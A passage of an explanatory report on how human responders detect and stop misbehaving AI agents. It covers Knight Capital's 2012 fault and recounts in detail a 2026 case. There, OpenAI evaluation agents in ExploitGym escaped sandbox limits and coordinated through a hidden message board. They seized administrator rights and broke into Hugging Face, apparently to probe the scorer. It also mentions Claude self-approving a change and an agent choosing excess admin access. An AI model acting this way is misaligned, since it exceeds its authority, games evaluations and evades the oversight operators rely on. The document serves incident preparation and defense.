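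*From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which the people overseeing a system become less aware of what it is doing, and less likely to be able to take over, as it becomes more reliable. They therefore detect problems late, and the usual sign is a warning that arrived well before anyone reacted to it. When a person approves an agent's actions one by one, another sign is a long run of approvals only seconds apart.

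Too many alarms cause a different error. Late confirmations at the shop could set off payment errors, mismatched order records and a fraud alert from the bank within minutes, and a responder who starts with the loudest alarm may spend her time on a symptom. Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights confuse people, and she wanted software to help sort the alarms, but she gave no figures for the confusion. False alarms add to it, since they can outnumber real ones when faults are rare. One sign of this error is that several people are working on separate symptoms without realising that the symptoms share a cause.

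### The wrong explanation and the fear of intervening

A responder with little information may settle on the first explanation that fits, interpret later evidence to match it, and then try to fix a fault that does not exist. A sign of this mistake is that the harm continues or grows after the fix, and people respond by repeating the fix or applying it to more machines.

AI agents can leave records that make this more likely. In another of Reed's stories, a user told Anthropic's Claude to check with him before changing a phrase in some software. Claude handed the work to a second agent, then approved the change itself on the user's behalf. A responder who found that approval later could easily assume a person had given it.

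Asking an AI system for a diagnosis can help or hurt. Reed cites a study by Dave Woods and other researchers in which nurses worked with AI predictions. With the most accurate predictions, the nurses performed 53% to 67% better than without AI, but with the most misleading ones, they performed 96% to 120% worse. They coped better with bad predictions when the AI system offered only an explanation and they drew the conclusion themselves. A U.S. Air Force review of about four decades of experience and research also lists longer decision times among the problems with decision aids, often without the hoped-for gain in accuracy.

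Fear of breaking something keeps the responder from acting at all. If she doesn't know what depends on the agent, she can imagine many disasters that stopping it might cause, while the harm from waiting another five minutes seems modest. So she asks for more information, looks for someone senior, or tries a small step that feels safe. Bainbridge observed that skilled people know they can take over adequately if they have to, and a responder who doesn't know the system lacks that assurance. This mechanism is plausible, but it has much less experimental support than the effects of being out of the loop. It is also hard to identify afterwards, because a frightened responder and a properly careful one leave much the same record.

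### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that its staff took about 45 minutes to stop. The software was conventional and involved no AI agent. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), issued after an investigation. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

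Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, staff set out to install new code on SMARS's eight servers to replace Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked his work. The new code reused an order marker that had once switched Power Peg on, so marked orders reaching the missed server would start the old function. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted the shares already bought or sold, so Power Peg would no longer stop once an order was filled.

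At 8.01 that morning, a Knight system began sending a group of staff emails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9.30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards.

Once trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders. Senior staff soon saw a large position growing in one of Knight's accounts. That account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly work out where this one came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display it, and nothing halted trading when the position exceeded it. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong.

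Knight's technology staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This spread the fault from one server to all eight, because Power Peg was still present on those seven and incoming orders now started it there too. The SEC does not explain why they removed the new code. They probably blamed it for the fault by mistake, since undoing the latest change is a common and often sensible remedy when software suddenly misbehaves.

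SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of stock it had sold without owning. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of the fault. Knight later paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

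The case is good evidence of how responders can make things worse, but not of how AI agents behave. SMARS could not look for another way to trade if somebody blocked it, and staff could read the faulty code. Responders might not have had either advantage with an AI agent.

### How much context a stop requires

Knight's staff could have disconnected SMARS from the market without understanding Power Peg. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A one-line rule might have saved more money than a thorough knowledge of the code. If the loss built up evenly, disconnecting SMARS after ten minutes would have limited it to about $100 million instead of $460 million.

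Bainbridge also thought that some shutdowns require little understanding of the situation. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommended doing it automatically. People can shut a process down by hand if it can safely wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. A process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought it should not be built. But an aircraft in flight has to be kept stable, because nobody can simply switch it off.

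Somebody still has to know which kind of system this is. Disconnecting SMARS would have delayed customers' orders that seven servers were handling correctly. That delay would have done little harm compared with losing $10 million a minute, but staff with a slow, inaccurate screen could not easily compare the two. A rule for disconnecting lets a responder act with little context, because somebody who knows the system well has already made this judgement.

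Experts who have never seen a system may also need less context than the thesis suggests. Many programmers would recognise the cause of the shop's repeated refunds without knowing anything about the agent. Bainbridge noted that practised responses can "buy time" for a proper diagnosis, but she cautioned that training people to recognise known faults does not prepare them for unknown ones. Knight's staff may have been following a familiar pattern when they removed the newest code.

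Familiarity can even be a handicap. Someone who has watched the refund agent behave well for six months may explain away a night of unusual behavior that a newcomer would question. Knight's staff were used to ignoring a type of email that an outsider might have opened. Responders benefit from specific knowledge, such as the usual number of refunds or which systems read the order records, but months of uneventful supervision don't reliably provide it.

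The amount of context a responder needs therefore depends on what she is about to do:

| Action | What the responder must know at the time |
|---|---|
| Cancel the agent's credential, if someone has already judged that a stop is tolerable | Which credential it is and how to cancel it |
| Block refunds but leave the agent running | What else the agent can do to satisfy a customer |
| Undo the latest change | What the older version will do with today's orders |
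| Stop a system that a hospital or power grid relies on | What depends on it and what can take over |
| Recover duplicate refunds | Which refunds were genuine |
| Restart the agent | What caused the fault and whether it is still there |

A website specialist with a one-page instruction can safely take the action in the first row. For the other rows, she should wake someone who knows the agent. If the interruption from cancelling the credential is tolerable, she should cancel it before she calls.

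## What responders knew and missed in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents misbehaving three times in the previous seven weeks, and each time the work either continued or soon resumed. These responders worked for the company that built the agents, so they were much better placed to respond than the lone responder at the shoe shop.

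The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access. The agents could still fetch approved software from Artifactory, an OpenAI-hosted package store that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass.

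### Three warnings before the breach

The trouble began on 12 May, during training, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. OpenAI meant these agents to work separately, but others found the notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to make Artifactory fetch things from the internet for them.

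Around then, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI does not say what the team concluded, whom it told or whether it considered stopping anything.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm because something was scanning the research network for ways into other machines. The responders diagnosed much of the problem. They traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies this decision and the observation in May as the warning signs.

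The responders apparently did not know that agents had taken control of Artifactory the evening before. At 20.15 UTC on 26 June, agents used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights, and within half an hour they created two administrator accounts. OpenAI first mentions staff finding evidence of this on 5 July. In June, the responders knew the agents' task and some of their connections, but were probably badly wrong about their permissions.

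The test itself may also have made the alarm look harmless. The agents' task in ExploitGym is to attack software, so a responder could easily take network scanning for part of the exercise. This is a guess, because OpenAI gives no reason for the advice.

The agents overloaded Artifactory, which failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders opened a security incident and found an unauthorised account and some added programs that could run commands. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. They also blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator rights, and on 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

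The response was quick, but it dealt with a break-in at one service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild cleared the message board only as a side effect. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. Yet the responders of 27 June had identified it eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it a month before that.

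### The restart and the breach

Evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service had failed on 6 July, which gave that belief some support. But at 00.06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, an agent reached a public website. Sixteen hours later the agents had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names.

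Deleting the old messages could not change what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the later attack while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI later found that training had also rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and for using improvised channels to work together. Deleting old notes might stop the shoe shop's agents from acting on them, but OpenAI's agents could rebuild the message board after responders wiped it.

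*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that from 8 to 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found and shared 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. On 11 July agents used a specially prepared dataset to make a Hugging Face server reveal its own credentials. At 16.07 UTC they ran their first command on one of the company's servers.

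OpenAI calculates that the agents went from running code on one server process to having administrative access across several clusters, or groups of linked machines, in under 13 hours. The most important step may have come sooner, when one stolen credential opened several clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises Hugging Face's 27 July report, puts that step at 22.43 UTC, six hours and 36 minutes after OpenAI's time for the first command.

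Hugging Face believed the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the answers but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

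A responder would have struggled to predict all this from the agents' task, but OpenAI's logs showed that on 26 May agents in unrelated research had used exposed Hugging Face credentials to write to that platform. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July breach. Still, anyone who knew about it on 5 July would have had a reason to ask which outside companies the agents might reach next.

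### How Hugging Face found and contained the intruder

Hugging Face's responders did not know whose agents they were facing, which model the agents used or what the agents' goal was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The software flagged the compromise by connecting several alerts, none of which revealed the intruder on its own.

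According to noze's summary of the later technical timeline, several security tools had produced alerts, but these were rated less severe than they should have been, and nobody connected them while the attack was running. This is less flattering than the earlier account, but the two can both be true if responders connected the alerts late. They must have done so by Monday 13 July, because the intruder's last recorded action was at 14.14 UTC that day, after the security team cut its network access.

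By then the agents had been extracting information from Hugging Face's servers for almost 58 hours, counting from OpenAI's record of the first disclosure. This fits Hugging Face's own figure of "roughly two and a half days", quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that about three days passed before detection, which is slightly longer than the whole intrusion lasted according to the companies' records.

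The intrusion began on a Saturday. About two-thirds of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed happened that weekend, according to noze's daily counts. The company has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests signals did not reliably reach responders that quickly before. It is unclear how many hours the weekend added to the response time.

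OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends. The last was at 12.03 UTC on a Sunday, just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. OpenAI does not name weekend staffing as a cause, and three dates are too few to show that it was one.

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that had let the intruder in, removed its access, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution. On 16 July it still did not know which model had attacked it, which shows that responders can contain harm without knowing its source. But only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves. Between 13 and 19 July agents turned back to OpenAI's own network.

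The attack was also weakening before Hugging Face cut it off. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators they identified. Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions on Saturday and 1,130 on Monday. Cutting access was still worthwhile, but doing so a day earlier would have prevented agents from copying private source code early on Monday.

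Responders had difficulty finding out what the intruder had done because most of its actions failed (Fortune, 2026) and they had to pick out the few that mattered. Hugging Face used AI-assisted log analysis for this. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's conclusion that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. The agents had also read some records of search queries.

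### From the July alert to the last shutdown

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert on 19 July was about unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory, and nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. Agents running on a different internal model had found keys and code that earlier agents left in Artifactory's storage, and had used them to regain administrator access. At 14.43 UTC, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, responders were still investigating and the agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security tools. At 16.48 an agent created another administrator account. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17.37, three minutes after an agent solved its assigned task.

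On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible.

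OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely that day. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving the model family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the models' weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family that had been running with little traffic, so the 23 July report had been incomplete. OpenAI does not link this checkpoint to any harm, but its late discovery suggests that even the developer lacked a full list of what was running.

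Before OpenAI published these dates, Reuters reported that the company noticed the attack only after someone notified the FBI, a claim repeated in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's later account fits the reported order of events, because Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July and OpenAI dates its own alert to 19 July.

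### Where the time went

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alert traced to the evaluation, 27 June | Breach begins, 11 July | 14 days |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | OpenAI's next reported alert, 19 July | 11 days |
| First code execution at Hugging Face | Administrative access across several clusters | Under 13 hours |
| Last recorded action in the Hugging Face attack, 13 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | Nearly 6 days |
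| OpenAI's alert, 12.03 UTC on 19 July | First evaluation runs stopped, 17.37 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | Last known checkpoint shut down, 29 July | 10 days |

Most of the delay in July was in detection. If OpenAI had received an alert when the agents ran their first command at Hugging Face, and had taken the same five hours and 34 minutes to start stopping them, it would have started at 21.41 UTC, only about an hour before the stolen credential gave them access to several clusters. The agents had already gained full control of one machine by then, but even this slow response could have prevented much of the damage.

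In June, the alert came quickly enough, but responders understood only part of what was happening and judged that it could continue, which it did for another 14 days.

### How far outsiders have checked the account

Almost everything known about OpenAI staff's decisions comes from OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts of agents' work. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could remove non-public information from their report. They write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

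Their review concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI defined this period. The review left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's network, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes. It is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved that week, but it does not test OpenAI's account of why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June or restarted evaluations on 7 July. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate OpenAI's main findings, but OpenAI hired it to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

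The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents and thinks these investigations could take weeks or months. noze points out that no independent forensic work has confirmed Hugging Face's timeline. The link between the two companies is still well supported, because each found the same stolen credentials in its own investigation.

OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ on how serious the missed warnings were. The technical report acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the shorter summary says they "should" have.

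### Why the warnings did not lead to a lasting stop

Missing context best explains the restart on 7 July. The leaders who handled the outage saw a compromised service and repaired it. If they had known that agents in separate sandboxes were cooperating and sharing ways onto the internet, they would have had a reason to look for other routes before running more evaluations. But missing context alone does not explain why responders let the evaluation run on 27 June, when they knew about the message board and the route into the network.

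The responders may not have understood what the facts they had meant. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so its responders had no precedent to learn from. It also acknowledges that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. Security staff and researchers could each see unauthorised messages between agents as a problem for the other group.

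Too little monitoring explains a different part of the failure. OpenAI already had software that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI has since widened this monitoring and claims that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since some agents wrote openly that their actions were unauthorised. However, OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from this incident, so catching the same behaviour afterwards is an easy test. Better monitoring could have shortened the 11 days after 8 July, but on 27 June an alarm did go off, and people investigated it.

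The evidence that responsibility was unclear is indirect. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, along with a 30-minute rule for severe alerts. These promises suggest that the old rules were unclear. OpenAI reports that on-call staff "advised" against stopping in June, but it doesn't say who made the final decision or who approved the July restart. Confusion over responsibility could also explain why the team's observations in May did not reach the leaders handling the outage.

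Reluctance to interrupt work is the least supported explanation. Staff let an evaluation continue after an alarm, and evaluations resumed two days after responders found that agents had taken control of a service. Taking that service offline on 5 July caused little disruption, because it had already failed. But people who thought the danger was small or over would also have let the evaluations continue. Once OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident, it stopped far more work despite the much greater disruption, which suggests the main problem was that staff had not recognised the danger.

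Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have prevented the breach. Responders stopped the agents and repaired the service on 5 July, but the agents were back on the internet within three days. A stop in June would probably have needed to last until someone had checked the sandbox for other ways out.

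## Preparing responders with records, roles and drills

The leaders who handled OpenAI's July outage did not know what another team had already seen. An operator can prevent some of this confusion by recording what each agent does and who is allowed to stop it, then checking that someone unfamiliar with the agents can use the records.

### A one-page record for each agent

The record for an agent should fit on one page, because the responder will read it while the harm is growing. It should list everything the agent's credentials allow, including actions its instructions forbid. It should also include figures for normal activity in busy and quiet periods, and how long the business can manage without the agent.

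Suppose the shoe shop also runs an agent that orders stock for its warehouse. Its record might look like this.

| Entry | Stock-ordering agent, two copies (record checked 1 October) |
|---|---|
| Owner | Priya Nair, purchasing, answers for what it does. Tom Hale, software, maintains it. |
| Task | Reorders shoes from 30 approved suppliers when stock runs low. |
| Permissions | Can place orders of up to £5,000 each, at most 60 an hour, cancel orders and edit stock counts. Cannot add suppliers or pay invoices. |
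| Credentials | Its own account, "stock-order", which opens the ordering system and the stock database. Nothing else uses this account. |
| Connected systems | Reads sales and stock counts. The website uses the same counts to decide which shoes to offer. |
| Normal activity | About 40 orders a day, worth £24,000, between 6.00 and 20.00. Up to 90 a day before Christmas. None at night. |
| Safe state | Account disabled, unsent orders on hold, and purchasing has a list of every order sent that day. |
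| If it stops | No effect for two days, then popular sizes start to run out. |
| Deadline | Suppliers cancel orders free of charge until 6.00 the next morning. |
| Who may stop it | Whoever is on call, without asking anyone. |
| Whom to call | Software duty phone, then purchasing duty phone. Both numbers always reach the person on shift. |

At two in the morning, the responder gets an alert that the agent has placed 80 orders since midnight. It should place none at night, though 80 would be ordinary for a whole day in December. She can see that the orders come to £400,000 at most, that stopping the agent will hurt nobody for two days, and that purchasing has four hours to cancel the orders. She disables the account and calls purchasing. She doesn't yet know what went wrong, but she knows to check whether the website is offering shoes that the warehouse doesn't have.

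The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), published by OASIS Open's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends an inventory of the models in use that lists each model's owners, data, risks and importance. A responder would also need entries on what an agent normally does and what happens if it stops, which have to come from people who work with it.

### Keeping the record current

Records go out of date because people can change an agent without updating its record. An engineer might fix a fault by granting the agent another permission, or the agent's owner might move to another job. A wrong record can be worse than none. If somebody let the ordering agent pay invoices last month without updating its record, the responder will read that it can't pay them and won't look for payments.

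Some records are wrong from the start. Jer Crane was mistaken about what his company's credential could do, so a record he wrote from memory would have repeated the mistake. A program that looks up what each credential can do would not depend on his memory. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly recommends automatically updated inventories of hardware, software and services, including those from suppliers, in its current incident-response guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025).

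At the shop, a nightly program could check the agent's account permissions, count its orders over the past month, and message the owner if either had changed. Any change to the normal range should require the owner's approval, because otherwise a fault that has run unnoticed for a month will become part of that range.

Commercial tools already do some of this. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a service for managing agents' accounts, shows each agent's owners, permissions and sign-ins, as well as its sponsor, the person accountable for the agent's purpose. If the sponsor leaves the company, the service makes their manager the new sponsor. This keeps the entry filled, but the manager may know nothing about the agent. Rencore, a software vendor, has a check that counts registered owners whose own accounts are disabled, which is a strong sign that nobody is looking after the agent.

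Such tools can't fill in the whole record. Microsoft's list would probably omit a key that an outside company issued and somebody saved in a file, like the one at PocketOS. Software also can't work out the safe state or how long the warehouse can wait. People have to write those entries and review them whenever the agent gains a tool or a connection. The shop should also keep a copy of the record outside its main systems. Nelson and colleagues suggest preparing a procedure for rebuilding an organisation's login system in an emergency, and nobody could log in to read the record while that was happening.

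### Why each agent needs its own identity

The stock-ordering agent has its own account, but the refund agent shares the accountants' credential. If the responder cancels that credential, she also locks out the accountants. The payment company's log lists the agent's refunds and the accountants' under the same account, so the shop can't tell from the log alone which ones to recover.

CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent that maintains software uses an engineer's credentials to make unapproved changes. CoSAI's *Who's Minding the Agent?* points out that the logs would implicate the engineer. CoSAI wants every agent to have an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary programs. An agent acting for a customer should present its own identity and the customer's, so that the log shows who acted and for whom. If it passes work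 to a second agent, the second should receive no more access than the first had, and cancelling the first agent's authority should cancel the second's too.

A responder also needs to choose how much to switch off. If one of the ten refund agents misbehaves, she should be able to disable it and leave the other nine running. On the night of the late confirmations, all ten have the same fault, so disabling them one by one would waste time. Microsoft lets administrators disable a single agent, every agent created from the same template, or all the agents in an organisation. It warns that disabling all of them can break other services and push teams towards less traceable accounts.

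The details of agent identity are still unsettled. CoSAI's paper recommends a short-lived identity for each agent in its summary and a persistent one in its main text. An operator can do both by giving the refund agent a permanent identity and each running copy a temporary one. But *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST discussion paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), still asks whether identity information should be temporary or fixed, what it must contain and how to revoke an agent's keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has released a summary of the comments and is still inviting more on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page does not include NIST's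 planned practice guide.

### Who does what, by day and at night

A record is of little use if the person reading it may not act on it. The shop could divide the work like this.

| Job | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate the response | Operations manager | Responder on call, until the duty manager answers |
| Investigate | Engineer who maintains the agent | Engineer on the software duty phone |
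| Stop the agent | Any of the people above | Responder on call, alone if necessary |
| Inform suppliers, customers and staff | Customer service manager | Duty manager |

Microsoft wants an incident commander who can combine what the experts report, and considers clear ownership more important than technical depth, so the coordinator does not have to be the best engineer. At night, one responder may have to do every job for the first few minutes. An incident that lasts into the next day needs replacements for the people who were up all night. Microsoft warns that exhaustion damages judgement, and recommends scheduled breaks and structured handovers.

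In CoSAI's table, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and an engineer does it after consulting legal and compliance staff. CoSAI tells readers to adapt the table, and they should do so for night shifts. If the shoe shop is losing £1,000 a minute, a ten-minute wait for a lawyer costs it £10,000. The shop can instead consult the lawyer months earlier, when it decides who may stop each agent.

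Nelson and colleagues likewise want a written policy on which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. Responders in those roles also need the access to do it. In Microsoft's service, anyone with an account in the organisation can view an agent's permissions, but only its owners, its sponsors and certain administrators can disable it. A responder could therefore be authorised to shut down an agent but lack the access to do so. She also can't count on finding a technical owner to do it, because Microsoft makes owners optional.

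Responders also need to know which events to handle. NIST's guidance covers cybersecurity incidents, which it defines as threats to information or systems "without lawful authority", or violations of law or security policy. The refund agent has a valid credential and there is no intruder, so a security team could reasonably decide that someone else should handle the problem. CoSAI avoids this gap by including a category for agents that take unexpected actions. The shop should state that its responders handle any agent operating outside its normal range, whatever the cause.

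### A central team or the people who run the system

The responder can come from a central team that covers every system or from the team that runs the agent. Nelson and colleagues describe organisations with one response team and larger ones with several, each covering part of the business. They want several teams to belong to a single coordinated body so that the teams train alike and share information. They give no data on which arrangement responds faster.

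A central team can provide round-the-clock cover with fewer people than separate teams would need. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Ten teams each doing this for their own agent would need 42 people. A central team is also more likely to connect alerts from different systems, which OpenAI's staff failed to do.

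The team that runs an agent knows far more about it than the central responder does, but someone usually has to wake its members, and they see only their own part of the business. It therefore makes sense for the central responder to stop the agent and coordinate, and for the agent's team to find the cause and judge when it can restart. A business as small as the shoe shop has no central team, so whoever is on call stops the agent and coordinates.

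An outside company can also provide the cover. Nelson and colleagues note that such a company may detect an attack sooner because it sees many customers at once. The contract has to specify whether the company may shut systems down, or its staff will lose time asking for permission.

### Three kinds of drill

In a discussion exercise, the people listed in the roles table meet while a leader reads out events, such as "It is ten past two, and a supplier has emailed to ask why you want 900 pairs of sandals." They say what they would do next and whom they would call, and the leader gives them further facts only if they say where they would look. The exercise takes an hour or two and can quickly reveal problems, such as two people each expecting the other to call the suppliers, but it can't show whether the controls work.

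An unannounced drill tests the controls for stopping the agent. The drill leader runs a copy of the agent against imitation suppliers, makes it order far too much, and lets the usual alarm reach whoever is on call. The responder has to stop it with the tools she would use in a real incident. The copy must have no credentials that work on live systems, and someone should check this beforehand, because the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was also supposed to be working in a test environment.

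In a handover drill, the operator gives the one-page record to someone who has never seen the agent and shows them an hour of its activity. The operator then asks what the agent can do, whether anything is wrong and what would happen if the newcomer stopped it. The person who wrote the record watches silently. If the newcomer gets stuck, the record usually needs correcting. Each person can do this only once per agent, so teams should swap members with each other for this drill.

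The operator should base the pass marks on the harm it can accept. If the refund agent is losing the shop £1,000 a minute and the shop will tolerate a loss of £10,000, it has ten minutes for the whole response. It might divide those ten minutes as follows.

| Part of the response | Pass mark | Drill that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | The responder acknowledges the alarm within 3 minutes of the first wrong refund | Unannounced stop |
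| Understanding | She names the agent's permissions and says whether its activity is normal within 3 minutes | Handover |
| Deciding | She gives the order to stop within 1 minute | Unannounced stop |
| Acting | The imitation payment company receives no refunds after 3 more minutes | Unannounced stop |

A responder who overlooks a permission should fail the handover, however quickly she answers. In some drills, the right response should be to leave the agent running, for example on a busy night after a sale. Otherwise people will learn to stop the agent at every alarm in a drill, and the shop won't learn anything about false stops.

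### Whether drills improve the response

The guidance recommends drills more confidently than its evidence supports. CoSAI recommends discussion exercises every quarter and hands-on drills in which teams measure their response times, but offers no data showing that quarterly is often enough. Nelson and colleagues rate exercises as a high priority, but write only that exercises "may provide helpful information" and prepare staff. Microsoft advises teams to rehearse novel scenarios and acknowledges that incident response for AI is "not a solved problem". Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, describes its framework for extending incident response to AI as conceptual.

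Even if simulator practice helps pilots and nuclear crews a lot, only part of that benefit would carry over to people responding to AI incidents. A reactor crew rehearses on a model of the plant it runs every day, while a responder who covers 30 agents may first encounter one of them during an incident. CoSAI's advice to rotate the scenarios may ease Bainbridge's worry about unknown faults, but it may not solve the problem.

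An operator's own drills will not settle the question quickly either. A responder with a 53% chance of failing each drill would still have about a 5% chance of passing four quarterly drills in a row (0.47⁴), so a year of perfect results can't rule out a failure rate of one in two. To be 95% confident that she fails less than one drill in ten, the operator would need to see 29 passes in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. At one drill a quarter, that takes more than seven years, and the agent will have changed many times by then.

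The times recorded in drills are more informative than whether responders passed. If understanding took one newcomer 20 minutes in the spring and another 4 minutes in the autumn, the record has probably improved, though the second newcomer may just have been quicker. An operator with 20 agents could run a fairer test by drilling its responders on ten chosen at random, then comparing their times on those ten with their times on the other ten in unannounced stops.

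## Limiting damage before a person can act

Even a responder who meets every pass mark in a drill needs several minutes, but the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds. Only measures already in place can limit harm that fast. They either prevent the agent from taking an action or limit the action's effects, slow it down or make it easier to undo.

### Permissions, delays, backups and staged release

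An agent's credential should have no more power than its task requires. The refund agent's £200 ceiling is only in its instructions, so it holds only while the agent follows them. Knight Capital's $2 million limit was useless because nothing enforced it. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, advises operators to assume that an agent may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Other software therefore has to enforce the limit, ideally at the payment company, where the agent can't change it.

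Some permissions are much broader than they look. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write rules that let certain commands run without their approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which software checks commands in place of the user. This mode keeps a rule that allows a code-formatting tool but suspends one that allows any Python program, because a Python program can do almost anything on the machine. Agents may also choose more access than they need. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control. The automatic check caught this.

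Narrow permissions don't help when the harmful action is part of the job. If the shop's agent has to delete duplicate order records, the shop can hide each deleted record immediately but erase it only after seven days, and email someone the list of pending deletions every morning. The agent's credential must not allow it to shorten the delay.

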